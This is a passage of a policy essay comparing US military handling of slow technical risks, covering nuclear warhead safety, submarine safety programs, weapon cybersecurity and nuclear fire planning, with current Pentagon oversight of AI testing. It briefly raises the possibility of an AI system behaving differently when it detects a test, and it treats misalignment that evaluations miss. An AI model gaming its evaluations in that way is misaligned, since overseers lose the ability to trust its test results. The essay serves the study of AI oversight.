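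In February 1988 Peurifoy, by then a vice president, tried to arrange a briefing through Troy Wade, the acting head of defense programs at the Department of Energy. Wade didn't reply. Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, took the matter to the department's undersecretary, who agreed that it was serious and referred him to Wade. In July a review led by Gordon Moe, a consultant, warned that "attention to safety has waned". Shortly before leaving in 1989, Welber signed another letter, which had been drafted for the undersecretary. He softened it and sent it to Wade instead, to protect Sandia's relations with the office it reported to. He got no reply.

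Luck played a large part in bringing warhead safety to the cabinet's attention. Senator John Glenn was campaigning for a colleague in New Mexico in April 1989 and stopped at Sandia, where Peurifoy briefed him. Glenn was about to visit a weapons plant with the new energy secretary, James Watkins, and offered to raise the subject with him. Moe then briefed Watkins and the defense secretary, Dick Cheney. Peurifoy almost missed the briefing because his superior wouldn't approve the travel.

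In May 1990 *The Washington Post* reported that the missiles were still on alert despite the laboratories' concerns. Cheney ordered them removed from alert bombers in June. A joint study by the two departments confirmed in July that the missiles' safety was inadequate, and Cheney made the order permanent in December.

This account relies heavily on Stevens, who calls his own history personal and candid. He spent three decades in the field and led the work that produced ENDS, so he had a stake in showing that others should have adopted it sooner. He admits that people could interpret the SRAM-A affair differently. Moe's review isn't independent confirmation, because Peurifoy was its technical adviser, Stevens a consultant and Brodie its executive secretary. The Drell panel offers better support because it made its own inquiry, though it drew on Moe's findings. It too was troubled that officials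 had left serious problems unaddressed for at least a decade.

### What the stockpile lacked in 1990

The panel counted weapons, while Kidder graded each type of warhead from A to D. Together they give this picture:

| Safety feature | First in the stockpile | Still missing in 1990–91 |
|---|---|---|
| ENDS | 1977 | 48% of weapons |
| Insensitive high explosive | 1979 | 75% of weapons |
| Fire-resistant pit | 1983 | All but two types of warhead |

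Kidder gave a D to 12 of the 31 types on his list, some of which were already being retired. A D meant a warhead had none of the three features. Eleven of the 12 had entered the stockpile by 1976. Only one of the 17 types that arrived from 1979 on got a D, a warhead for the Army's Lance missile. New weapons were therefore much safer, and the delay was mostly in dealing with old ones.

One-point safety, which all of these warheads were supposed to have, also began to look less certain. From about 1988, computers were powerful enough to simulate an accidental explosion in three dimensions. The Drell panel reported that the earlier two-dimensional calculations had sometimes been misleading, and that some warheads had a greater risk of an unintended nuclear explosion than experts had believed.

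### Why the fixes were late

Officials usually argued against retrofitting old weapons by saying that a replacement was on its way. This was reasonable, because a retrofit might add only ENDS, while a new weapon could have every safety feature and better performance. Even a cheap part is expensive to install in thousands of weapons, and the plants also had new weapons to build. But new weapons often arrived late or not at all. The Department of Energy canceled the B77 in December 1977 because it cost too much. Several projects to replace the SRAM-A were also canceled over the following decade, while the missile stayed on alert. Each time, it could seem sensible to wait a few more years for the next replacement.

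The B77 also gave ENDS an undeserved reputation for being expensive. Livermore complained that Sandia's design was pricing new weapons "out of the market". Stevens says later reviews blamed the bomb's cost on the number of new technologies in it. The Drell panel described ENDS as relatively simple and inexpensive.

Insensitive explosive was a harder choice because it was heavier. In 1983 the Navy was choosing a warhead for its Trident II submarine missile, which carried eight of them. Using insensitive explosive would have meant carrying seven warheads, losing perhaps 10% of the missile's range, or accepting slightly less powerful warheads. The Navy kept the conventional explosive, arguing that the safety benefit was minor because it handled its missiles far from the public.

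The Trident's layout made that decision riskier. Its warheads sat around the third-stage rocket motor, whose propellant could detonate if someone dropped the missile during loading. Safer propellant for that stage would have reduced the missile's range by less than 4%. Kidder writes that after the panel's report, the Navy began loading each missile into its tube before attaching the warheads, which removed most of the danger without changing the missile.

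Officials also tended to assume that an accident was unlikely, and they wanted numbers before acting. When the two departments studied the SRAM-A, Robert Barker, the Pentagon official who set the terms, required estimates of specific probabilities. Sandia had long argued that nobody could predict how an old weapon's wiring would behave in a fire, so nobody knew the probabilities he wanted. The panel agreed that no test or calculation could confirm odds of one in a million for every possible accident. It wanted those who said a weapon was safe to bear the burden of proof.

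Competition with the Soviet Union explains the Trident decision much better than the slow spread of ENDS. A safer Trident would have had less range or fewer warheads, while ENDS hardly affected a weapon's performance. Détente also didn't speed up the work, since Fowler's 1974 letter led mainly to studies. Officials' short time horizons fit the delay better, but the managers who opposed Peurifoy in 1974 were civilians in long laboratory careers, and they seem to have cared more about Sandia's reputation and research budget.

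### The military's case

The armed services had good reasons to be wary of changing weapons that worked. In the 1960s a safety device in the W47, a warhead for the Navy's Polaris missile, was so unreliable that the Navy lost confidence the warheads would explode. After years of failed repairs, it had to replace them all. An unreliable deterrent could also have been dangerous during the Cold War, and the services would have had to answer for its failure.

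The people responsible for the weapons also handled them carefully. The Drell panel visited a Trident base and a bomber base and praised the staff's "extreme care and high professionalism." When calculations revealed a fault in some nuclear artillery shells, the government modified them quickly. No American nuclear weapon has ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident.

That record is reassuring about some dangers but provides very little evidence about others. At Palomares and Thule, the explosive in six bombs went off without a nuclear yield, which is direct evidence that one-point safety worked. But six bombs is a small sample. Even if each had had a 39% chance of a nuclear yield, there would have been a 5% chance of seeing none.

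The record is even weaker evidence that the odds were near Walske's limit of one in a million. The United States had about 30 serious nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1968. If each had the same chance *p* of causing a nuclear explosion, the chance of none in 30 would be (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. With 95% confidence, then, we can rule out only odds worse than about one in ten. Confirming Walske's limit from experience alone would take about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion. Even 30 is a generous count, because until 1957 many bombs carried their nuclear material in a separate capsule and could not produce a nuclear explosion without it.

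The lack of an accidental nuclear explosion doesn't show whether the delay was wise. Suppose that in the 16 years after Fowler's letter there was one serious accident a year, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a nuclear explosion. The total risk would have been about 1.6%. Most people would consider that far too high for a nuclear explosion on American soil, but there would still have been a 98.4% chance that none occurred.

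### Two agencies, each able to wait for the other

The armed services set the requirements for each weapon and held it once it was finished. The AEC and its successors designed and built it, and the two sides shared responsibility for its safety. A 1974 law required the government to consider moving the whole weapons program to the Pentagon. Stevens and a Livermore colleague, Marv Gustavson, argued that two agencies should each judge safety independently, and the final report agreed.

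Having a second agency did give critics some power. Members of the joint safety groups filed about 50 dissenting opinions between 1960 and 1975, and the lone civilian member submitted more than 90% of them. In one case Richard Shay, the AEC's member, argued that a knowledgeable sailor could get past a metal shield on a Polaris missile and launch it. Two military colleagues supported him at first, but withdrew their support when the Navy proposed immediate fixes. Shay demonstrated how easily someone could get through the shield, and the Navy eventually spent millions of dollars on changes.

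But neither side could easily make the other act. Sandia could refuse to build a new weapon without ENDS, but it could only recommend changes to weapons the services already had. The Pentagon could point out that the laboratories were responsible for the design. By the late 1980s the civilian side had also grown weaker. The Drell panel found that the Department of Energy's top weapons post had been vacant or filled by an acting official for more than three years. A one-star admiral chaired the new joint safety committee, whose members included two-star generals or admirals. The panel thought this put the chair's career at risk whenever safety and the services' wishes conflicted.

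It recommended that independent teams look for flaws in every weapon and be able to go directly to the secretaries of defense and energy if the designers disagreed. It also recommended that the Department of Energy chair the Nuclear Weapons Council, the departments' top joint body on weapons, whenever safety was on the agenda, because the Pentagon held two of the council's three seats.

The panel set a goal that every weapon have ENDS, and that every weapon carried on aircraft also have insensitive explosive and fire-resistant pits. Adding insensitive explosive to old warheads would have required extensive underground testing, because a new explosive changes the nuclear design. Kidder estimated that giving the whole 1995 stockpile both ENDS and insensitive explosive would take about 80 nuclear tests, but that retiring old weapons sooner would reduce the number to about 20.

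The government mostly chose to retire the weapons. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush canceled the missile meant to replace the SRAM-A and retired much of the arsenal that had worried Peurifoy. A later assessment, also titled *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, found that retirements had resolved most of the panel's concerns. It described the weapons that would remain under START II, a 1993 arms treaty, as fully protected against accidental nuclear explosion, a stronger claim than the panel thought anyone could prove.

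## How have armed services handled other slow technical risks?

Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat, about one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one. The Navy and the other services have done much worse with security flaws in their weapons' software. For decades, American nuclear planners also left fire damage out of their strike plans. These cases differ in how visible the harm was and whom it threatened, which helps explain why the services took some hazards more seriously than others.

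### The loss of the Thresher

USS *Thresher*, the first of a new class of fast, deep-diving nuclear submarines, sank during a test dive on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air system apparently froze and blocked the pipes.

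Tests during *Thresher*'s last stay in the shipyard had given a warning. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints that had to withstand full sea pressure. Workers tested only as many as they could without delaying the ship, 145 in all, using ultrasound, which was then a new technique. About 14% of those joints were substandard, which implies more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine. It isn't clear whether anyone did that calculation before the submarine went to sea.

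After the sinking, the Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could dive, set up a safety program called SUBSAFE in less than two months, and issued the certification rules that December. According to the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which is responsible for the design and upkeep of Navy ships, there had been no true doctrinal guide to submarine safety before then. The Navy therefore invested in safety after the disaster, even though the shipyard had some of the evidence beforehand.

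### How SUBSAFE works

SUBSAFE covers only the parts of a submarine that keep water out and the parts that let it surface if water gets in. Other programs cover fire, weapons and the reactor. Under SUBSAFE, the Navy certifies the design, materials, fabrication and testing of each covered part, and a submarine cannot operate unrestricted until it is certified.

Suppose a shipyard replaces a pipe joint inside the boundary. Someone has to authorize the job in writing and state the standard it must meet. The yard has to know where the material came from, and NAVSEA reports that the records can go back to the quarry. Workers test the joint and sign for what they did. Independent reviewers check the paperwork, and the Navy keeps it for the life of the submarine. Without these records the joint doesn't count as certified, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", as Sullivan put it.

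Three offices at headquarters share control. Program managers are responsible for cost, schedule and compliance. Engineers with formal technical authority set the requirements and approve or reject exceptions. A safety office audits shipyards, contractors, the fleet and headquarters. The official who signs the final certificate comes from the side that builds or maintains submarines, but must first confirm that the others agree and resolve any dissent. A program manager who is running late therefore can't skip a required test without persuading someone who isn't responsible for the schedule.

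The Navy had lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarine by 2003, and Orzalli, a retired rear admiral who chaired the program's oversight committee, reports that this was still true after the program's first 50 years. The only submarine lost since *Thresher*, USS *Scorpion*, sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. It was still uncertified five years after the program began, but Sullivan said the evidence suggested that SUBSAFE would not have saved it.

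At the rate before *Thresher* sank, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in the next 40 years. SUBSAFE probably doesn't account for the whole drop in losses, because the submarines of 1915 were far cruder than those of 1963 and later designs would have been safer anyway. But the program addressed all the faults the sinking exposed in specifications, construction, maintenance and operation.

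The program also began to decay after about 20 years of success. The Navy ordered a full evaluation in 1984 and created the independent safety office the following year. The office's audits found discrepancies, and a group of senior engineers then found complacency and a tendency to treat standards as goals instead of requirements. The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 made their review more urgent, but the Navy had begun investigating before then, without having lost another submarine. Since then it has tried to keep staff mindful of the loss of *Thresher*. In annual training, they listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

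### Naval Reactors

The Navy's nuclear propulsion program, usually called Naval Reactors, is a better example of investment before a disaster. Admiral Hyman Rickover built it up from the late 1940s and ran it until 1982. The Navy gave him unusual control over reactor design and operator training without waiting for a serious reactor accident.

The government wrote much of this arrangement into law as Rickover left. President Reagan's executive order of February 1, 1982 (Reagan Library) gives the director an eight-year term and, if the director is a naval officer, nomination to the rank of full admiral. The director holds posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and the president must approve the appointment. Ending the term early requires the agreement of both the Navy secretary and the energy secretary, which gives the director some protection if keeping a ship in port annoys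 fleet commanders.

A later statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *50 USC 2406*, gives the director of Naval Reactors direct access to the energy secretary. According to the Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy*, the program has "cradle-to-grave responsibility" for naval nuclear propulsion, and a small headquarters staff controls its facilities, including those for training. The director has authority from both departments and can't easily blame either, whereas responsibility for warheads was divided and each side could wait for the other to act.

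A director's eight-year term would also change the decision in the earlier example of an officer facing a 2% yearly hazard. The expected loss over the term is about 15 units, more than the 10 units the fix requires, so the director orders the fix that the two-year officer declined. Directors do serve terms this long. Admiral Frank Caldwell, for example, held the job from August 2015 to January 2024 (Randall, 2024, *Naval Reactors Conducts Change of Command*).

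It is harder to know how much the fixed term contributes. Rickover served for more than three decades without one, and his successors inherited his standards and the people he had trained. The Navy also has other reasons to keep its reactors safe, since crews live within a short walk of them and it needs the public to accept nuclear ships in its ports.

Much of the praise for both programs comes from people who ran them. After the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, the House Committee on Science invited Sullivan and the director of Naval Reactors to describe methods that NASA might learn from. Bowman (2003), *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*, covers the director's appearance. Neither man was a neutral judge, but Sullivan's main claim is easier to trust than most claims of this kind because a lost submarine is hard to hide.

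### Security flaws in weapon software

The military had plenty of warning about insecure software. In 1996 GAO reported that attackers had seized control of entire defense systems, including some that supported weapons. The Pentagon worked to protect its office networks, but officials told GAO that until around 2014 the department paid little attention to cybersecurity when buying weapons.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) drew on cybersecurity test reports from 2012 to 2017 on selected weapons in development and on interviews with officials from nine major programs. In nearly every program that reached operational testing, test teams had found flaws that could make a mission fail. One two-person team got into a weapon system in an hour and gained full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third made a message appear on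 operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to keep going.

Operators often didn't notice the intrusions. One test team worked inside a system for several weeks without being detected. Another briefly disabled a system by rebooting it, and its operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. In another test, the intrusion alarm worked correctly, but operators had learned to ignore it because it was always red.

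The program offices' response was more worrying than the flaws. Many officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity assessment. They cited the security controls they had installed. Others called the tests unrealistic because the testers had more information than an enemy would. Officials at the National Security Agency and the test organizations replied that a real attacker could spend months or years on a target, while most tests lasted a few days to a few weeks. One test team had only 41 hours.

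Known flaws also sometimes went unfixed. In one case a program had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and testers used the same flaws to take control again. Officials said they had worked out a solution but that a contractor's error had kept it from being put in place.

GAO's nine programs were not a representative sample, and some of the flaws may have disappeared before the weapons reached the field. Delay can also be justified. One program was supposed to install software patches within 21 days, but testing a patch properly could take months, and a bad patch in an aircraft could be catastrophic. None of this explains why programs kept default passwords that anyone could look up on the internet. Changing them would have taken almost no time or money and given no advantage to a rival, so bureaucracy seems a likelier cause of this neglect than the pressure of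 an arms race.

The Pentagon has improved since then. By 2018 it had issued or revised at least 15 policies, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that programs were doing more tests during development. But of the five programs whose contracts GAO examined, three had signed contracts with no cybersecurity requirements, and contractors only have to deliver what the contract says. GAO asked the Army, Navy and Marine Corps to write guidance on including these requirements in contracts. The Air Force already had such guidance, and the Army published its own in March 2022. In May 2026, Navy officials said they expected to finish theirs by the end of fiscal 2028, more than seven years after GAO's request. GAO raised the matter again that July in *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to the defense secretary.

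Other evidence from the past year suggests the problem goes beyond paperwork. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the defense of the Pentagon's networks, warned in September that decades of delayed maintenance had left them in "potential peril", according to *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026). In its fiscal 2025 report, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees weapons testing independently of the services, had too little data to judge whether the combined system Cyber Command uses for its own operations would withstand a cyberattack. The report repeated advice from the previous two reports. DOT&E has also dropped 90 of the 173 programs on its oversight list, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

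Insecure software is the closest of these cases to a misaligned AI system, because a weapon can work perfectly in ordinary use and still contain the flaw. It also shows a limit to copying SUBSAFE. Engineers know what a sound pipe joint looks like, so a complete record of materials, work and tests is good evidence that the joint will hold. Even complete records of security controls are much weaker evidence that software is secure, since testers routinely got past controls that weapon programs had installed badly. Officials told GAO that trying to break in was a better guide than compliance documents. Nobody yet has a test for AI misalignment as dependable as a pressure test on a pipe.

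### The fires that planners left out

Organizations can also miss a danger because they have become very good at measuring something else. In *Whole World on Fire*, Lynn Eden, a research scholar at Stanford University, asks why the US government learned to predict nuclear blast damage so well but left fire damage out of its war plans for more than half a century. FSI's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War* quotes her estimate that a nuclear firestorm would reach two to five times farther than blast damage. Even at twice the distance, the fire would cover four times the area. Eden argues that planners therefore underestimated the destruction and that the country built far more warheads than its plans required.

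Her explanation begins with the Air Force's prewar doctrine of precision bombing, which aimed to destroy particular buildings. To plan such attacks, the Air Force needed to know how much blast a structure could withstand, so it recruited people who could find out. Their tests led to better blast predictions, which became a routine part of planning. Fire received no comparable effort, so it still seemed too unpredictable to include. In a review of the book, Cunningham (2005) retells a physicist's complaint that investigators at the 1950s weapons tests were worrying about whether a nail had come out of a wall when everything had burned down.

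In *Book Review on Fire* (2005), the weapons physicist Harold Brode supports much of this from experience. He spent the first few decades of his career studying blast, largely because planners wanted it. He recalls that structural engineers helped create the targeting method but that no comparable fire experts took part. Some of the teams that surveyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki complained that fire damage made it harder to assess the blast. Brode admits that he is not disinterested, since Eden relied heavily on his work.

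Zimmerman (2005) was much more critical in a review for *Physics Today*. He pointed out that nobody had reliable methods for calculating mass fires until the 1980s, so earlier planners had nothing to put in their plans. He also accused Eden of alleging a conspiracy. Eden replied that she had argued against that idea, and Brode saw no conspiracy either. Zimmerman's explanation was inertia, which is fairly close to Eden's.

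His point about the calculations is stronger. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that Atomic Archive reproduces, found that despite intense research there was still no basis for estimating the probability of mass fires. It would be unfair to blame planners in 1960 for leaving out a number that nobody could calculate. But researchers might have developed the methods sooner if fire had received some of the attention that went to blast. Once the methods existed, the Pentagon came close to using them but decided against it in 1992.

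Some scientists still doubted that anyone could predict such fires. Eden (2006), in *Response to My Critics*, acknowledges this and says she treated the science as settled because Brode and another physicist, Theodore Postol, had convinced her. If they were wrong, the case that the military neglected fire damage is much weaker. Eden also looked for signs that officers had avoided the subject because it was horrifying or because they feared public disgust, and found no sign of either.

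Short tours and rivalry don't explain this case well. Brode worked on weapons effects for decades, and counting fire would have made each American warhead look more powerful. The planners had answered the question they were given very well. An AI program that scores its models on how many tasks they complete could similarly learn a lot about reliability but almost nothing about misalignment.

### What separates success from neglect

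Four conditions help to explain the differences:

| Case | A visible disaster came first | Long tenure | Power to stop work | Harm to the service's own people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE | Yes | Not required | Yes | Yes |
| Naval Reactors | No | Eight-year term | Yes | Yes |
| Weapon cybersecurity | No | No | Testers could not compel repairs | Possible, mainly in war |
| Nuclear fire damage | Only in enemy cities | Among some experts | No | No |

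Naval Reactors shows that a service doesn't always need a disaster to make it act. A disaster may not be enough either, since most of the older warheads went many years without safer parts after the crashes at Palomares and Thule.

Long tenure helps when it comes with responsibility for the hazard. Rickover and his successors could expect to still be in office when a bad reactor design failed. Brode's job was to study blast, so his long career gave him deep knowledge of it and led him to study fire only later.

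A service has a strong reason to care about dangers to its own people, and submariners' lives depend on SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program. A hacked aircraft could also kill its pilot, and bomber crews slept near warheads that lacked modern safety features, but people rarely saw any sign of these dangers. The loss of *Thresher*, which led to SUBSAFE, made the danger to submariners obvious by killing 129 people.

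The power to stop work is the explanation that best fits the four cases. Both successful programs had it, and nobody responsible for cybersecurity or fire damage did. A generally careful or careless culture can't be the whole explanation, because the Navy won't send an uncertified submarine on unrestricted operations, yet it expects to take until 2028 to tell its program offices how to put cybersecurity into a contract.

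Four cases are too few to isolate one cause, and I would not read the table as proof that a veto produces safety. The Navy gave its submarine engineers the power to hold back a ship after the loss of *Thresher* had convinced Navy leaders that the engineers needed it. A cybersecurity office with the same power on paper might use it very little if its superiors expected it never to delay a weapon.

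## How does the Pentagon check its AI systems now?

The Pentagon adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2020, but by April 2026 it had finished only a little over half of the tasks it had set itself to implement them. In 2025 it halved the staff of the office that oversees weapons testing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since told the department to make new AI models available within 30 days of their release, and President Trump has told it to make sure people can control them. The Pentagon is short of the testers it needs to carry out both orders.

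### The rules

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. One is that AI should be "governable", meaning that people can detect unintended behavior and switch off a system that shows it. A memo in May 2021 added six tenets for applying the principles, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks.

The department calls its whole approach Responsible AI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report to Congress, officials expected it to speed up adoption because people hesitate to use systems they don't trust. There is therefore a better argument for safety work than there was for coded locks on warheads, which nobody expected to bring the warheads into service sooner. But an official whose goal is trust may stop testing a system once users are comfortable with it, even if their trust is misplaced.

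The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the Pentagon's AI policy and both promotes AI across the department and oversees its responsible use. It writes the guidance, and the armed services and defense agencies carry it out with their own staff. Similarly, Sandia could recommend fixes to old warheads, but the Pentagon had to agree to make them. CDAO's head reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025, when the department moved the office down a level, under the undersecretary for research and engineering.

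The Responsible AI tenets are also fairly weak as rules. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, said they came in a memo and are "not a department instruction", according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

Weapons come under a stronger rule, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in 2012 to reduce the chance and the consequences of failures in weapons that can act on their own. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains that the directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once someone activates it, it can select and attack targets without further human involvement. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Both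 kinds must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". That phrase has no formal definition, and American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

A weapon can move from one category to the other without any change to its hardware. The defense company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises. In 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still had to decide whether to attack each target. If a commander dropped that step, the drone would become an autonomous weapon, and an inspector could not tell by looking only at the drone.

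The directive fits AI agents poorly, because an agent that analyzes intelligence, proposes a plan and carries out some of the steps may shape an attack without being a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research organization CSIS, proposes treating the software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Even that would probably not cover self-improving AI, because a system that trains its successor may have nothing to do with targets. The Responsible AI tenets would apply to it, but they are weaker than the directive.

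The Pentagon has begun to regulate AI that writes software. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that new guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on September 8. AI that helps write an ordinary program is much less advanced than AI that designs the next AI model, but the department would need similar procedures for both, such as a rule on who reviews the code.

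### What GAO found in ten projects

GAO spent two years, from September 2024 to October 2026, looking at how the department applied its Responsible AI guidance. It surveyed the five armed services and five other organizations, including the Defense Intelligence Agency and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) and NPR report these answers:

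| Subject | Answers for the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six offices had identified some; four had not |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it; three didn't know |
| Project requirements that matched the tenets | Four said there were none |
| A body to oversee the AI | Nine had set one up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had set them up in guidance or begun to |

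The answers on monitoring are the most worrying, because monitoring is the main protection against problems that tests miss. Czyz noted that some of the projects were at an early stage, so the three officials may not have had a plan yet. The four offices that had identified no risks may have had harmless systems, or they may not have looked very hard.

GAO warned that ten projects can't represent the whole department, which had reported 378 by February 2026 and probably had more. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, three out of ten would fit a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before Hegseth ordered the department to move faster, so conditions may have changed.

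GAO also found, without relying on the survey, that CDAO's Responsible AI division was understaffed. The department authorized ten positions for the division in 2023, including an AI ethicist, but had filled only three by February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. Three people can't closely follow 378 projects, even though the services do most of the detailed work.

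The main forum for discussing Responsible AI across the department, a working council set up in 2021, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. According to EconoTimes, they had also been working on a governmentwide effort to manage AI risks, so some of the work that displaced the meetings was also about safety. But officials from four organizations told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning how others were handling oversight while it built its own system. The council still has no charter, and GAO thinks it could stop meeting again.

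By April 2026, four years after the plan came out, 29 of its 64 lines of effort (45%) were still unfinished, according to CDAO's records. Judged against its own plan, the department has underinvested in Responsible AI. Competition with China can't easily explain this, because seven more salaries are a tiny expense for the Pentagon, and a charter costs almost nothing and delays no weapon. Neglect of measures this cheap suggests bureaucratic causes, such as reorganizations and the lack of a senior official accountable for the unfinished work.

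The department agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, which were to write a charter and deal with the staff shortage. It had done neither by October 22, only eight days after the report appeared.

GAO had already asked the department to define and count its AI workforce. According to GAO, its recommendation that CDAO set a timeline for doing so is still open, and in 2024 the department said it would need more money to comply fully. Until the department knows how many AI specialists it has, it will have trouble judging how many more testers it needs.

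### Half the staff for overseeing weapons tests

The military services test their weapons. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent overseer of weapons testing, reviews their plans, checks that they carried out the tests properly, and sends Congress its own assessment of whether the weapons work. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, called the office "the hammer" because the services know that Congress and the press will read its reports.

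In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and to end its contractor support within about a week. According to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, he said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", and that the cuts would save $300 million a year and get weapons to troops faster.

The contractors did much of the technical work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* gives their number as between 100 and 200. If they are included, the office shrank from between 194 and 294 people to 46, a cut of 76% to 84%. Greg Zacharias, DOT&E's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, estimated the cut at about 80% and predicted that the remaining staff would fail at their mission.

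A former senior defense official, however, told Defense One that the cuts to DOT&E were unlikely to make equipment less safe, because the services have strong test organizations of their own. The official would have worried more about a change in testing standards. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, thought DOT&E was valuable but burdensome, and said that scaling it back might make some sense because its scope had grown.

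A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programs on its list. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, or programs in fields where they lacked expertise, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. Stopping work on one support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. Staff also worried that the services might avoid some tests by using a faster acquisition route called the middle tier.

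These warnings come from people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, and GAO didn't report any weapon failures caused by the cuts. But it would be early to expect any, since a program that skipped a test in 2025 might not put its weapon into combat for years.

Before the cuts, the office had about 1.8 programs per staff member. With 46 people and the same list of programs, it would have had about 3.8. Neither figure counts the contractors, so the real change was larger. GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle.

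LaPlante expects the Pentagon to need more test specialists as weapons rely more on AI and complex software. An office with too few experts in existing weapons will struggle to judge whether an AI system behaves differently when it detects a test. DOT&E's oversight also centers on weapons, so it may never examine a general-purpose model that officers use for planning.

### The order to move faster

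On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) for the Defense Department, which has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025. He called military AI a race, told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a system pursues the aims its developers intended. If Hegseth meant that, he was telling the department to accept some misaligned AI to avoid falling behind. But officials also use the word for agreement among offices, and he may have meant that instead. His sentence comes in a paragraph about learning speed and adoption rates, and elsewhere in the strategy he uses "aligned" for efforts and policies that fit together. In a speech the same month, quoted by NPR, he complained about "staffing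 and committee cycles measured in months and years" and then made the same point about alignment.

The bureaucratic meaning fits the context somewhat better, but Hegseth didn't define the word, and an official could reasonably take it either way. The two meanings may lead to the same result in practice, because a tester who wants another month to look for misalignment is asking for the kind of delay that the strategy tells officials to avoid. Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must remove obstacles, and tells them to approach risk "as if we were at war".

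CDAO must agree on a delivery schedule with AI companies to meet the 30-day deadline for new models. Those 30 days have to cover security approval, installation on classified networks, and any testing. If approval and installation took 20 days, testers would have ten. METR's study inside Anthropic took eleven weeks, although it was about the pace of research rather than the safety of one model.

Hegseth asked for a schedule that "enables" deployment within 30 days, so officials could still hold back a model they distrusted. But he also made this speed a primary criterion for buying models, which puts a company at a disadvantage if its models need longer checks.

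The department's choice of what to measure could matter even more, because measures of usage and of impact on missions will largely determine which projects get money later. CDAO also has to report every month on how quickly seven leading AI projects deploy and update their systems, and to rank many others by speed and impact. The public part of the strategy includes no comparable measure of near-accidents or of how thoroughly anyone has tested a system. A project leader who fields a model in 25 days will score better on speed than one who spends 60 days testing it first.

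The Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements that aren't in law, meets monthly under the undersecretary for research and engineering. The undersecretary also supervises CDAO and receives the monthly reports on speed, so the same official hears about delays and can remove the rules that cause them. The law requires much of DOT&E's work, but the Responsible AI tenets and Directive 3000.09 are policies, so the strategy's wording seems to let the board waive them.

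Some of the barriers should probably be removed. Hegseth has proposed, for example, that offices accept each other's security approvals, which would save time by skipping only tests that someone had already done. But the board's members would have to know which requirements are duplicates and which are the only check on a serious fault. They will have fewer independent experts to ask than they would have had in 2024.

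The strategy also required new AI contracts to permit "any lawful use" by July 8. Companies that accept this term can't forbid particular lawful military uses, which was part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A company might forbid a use because it objects to it or because it doubts that its model can do the job safely. The term rules out both kinds of limit, so the department has to decide for itself what a model is fit to do.

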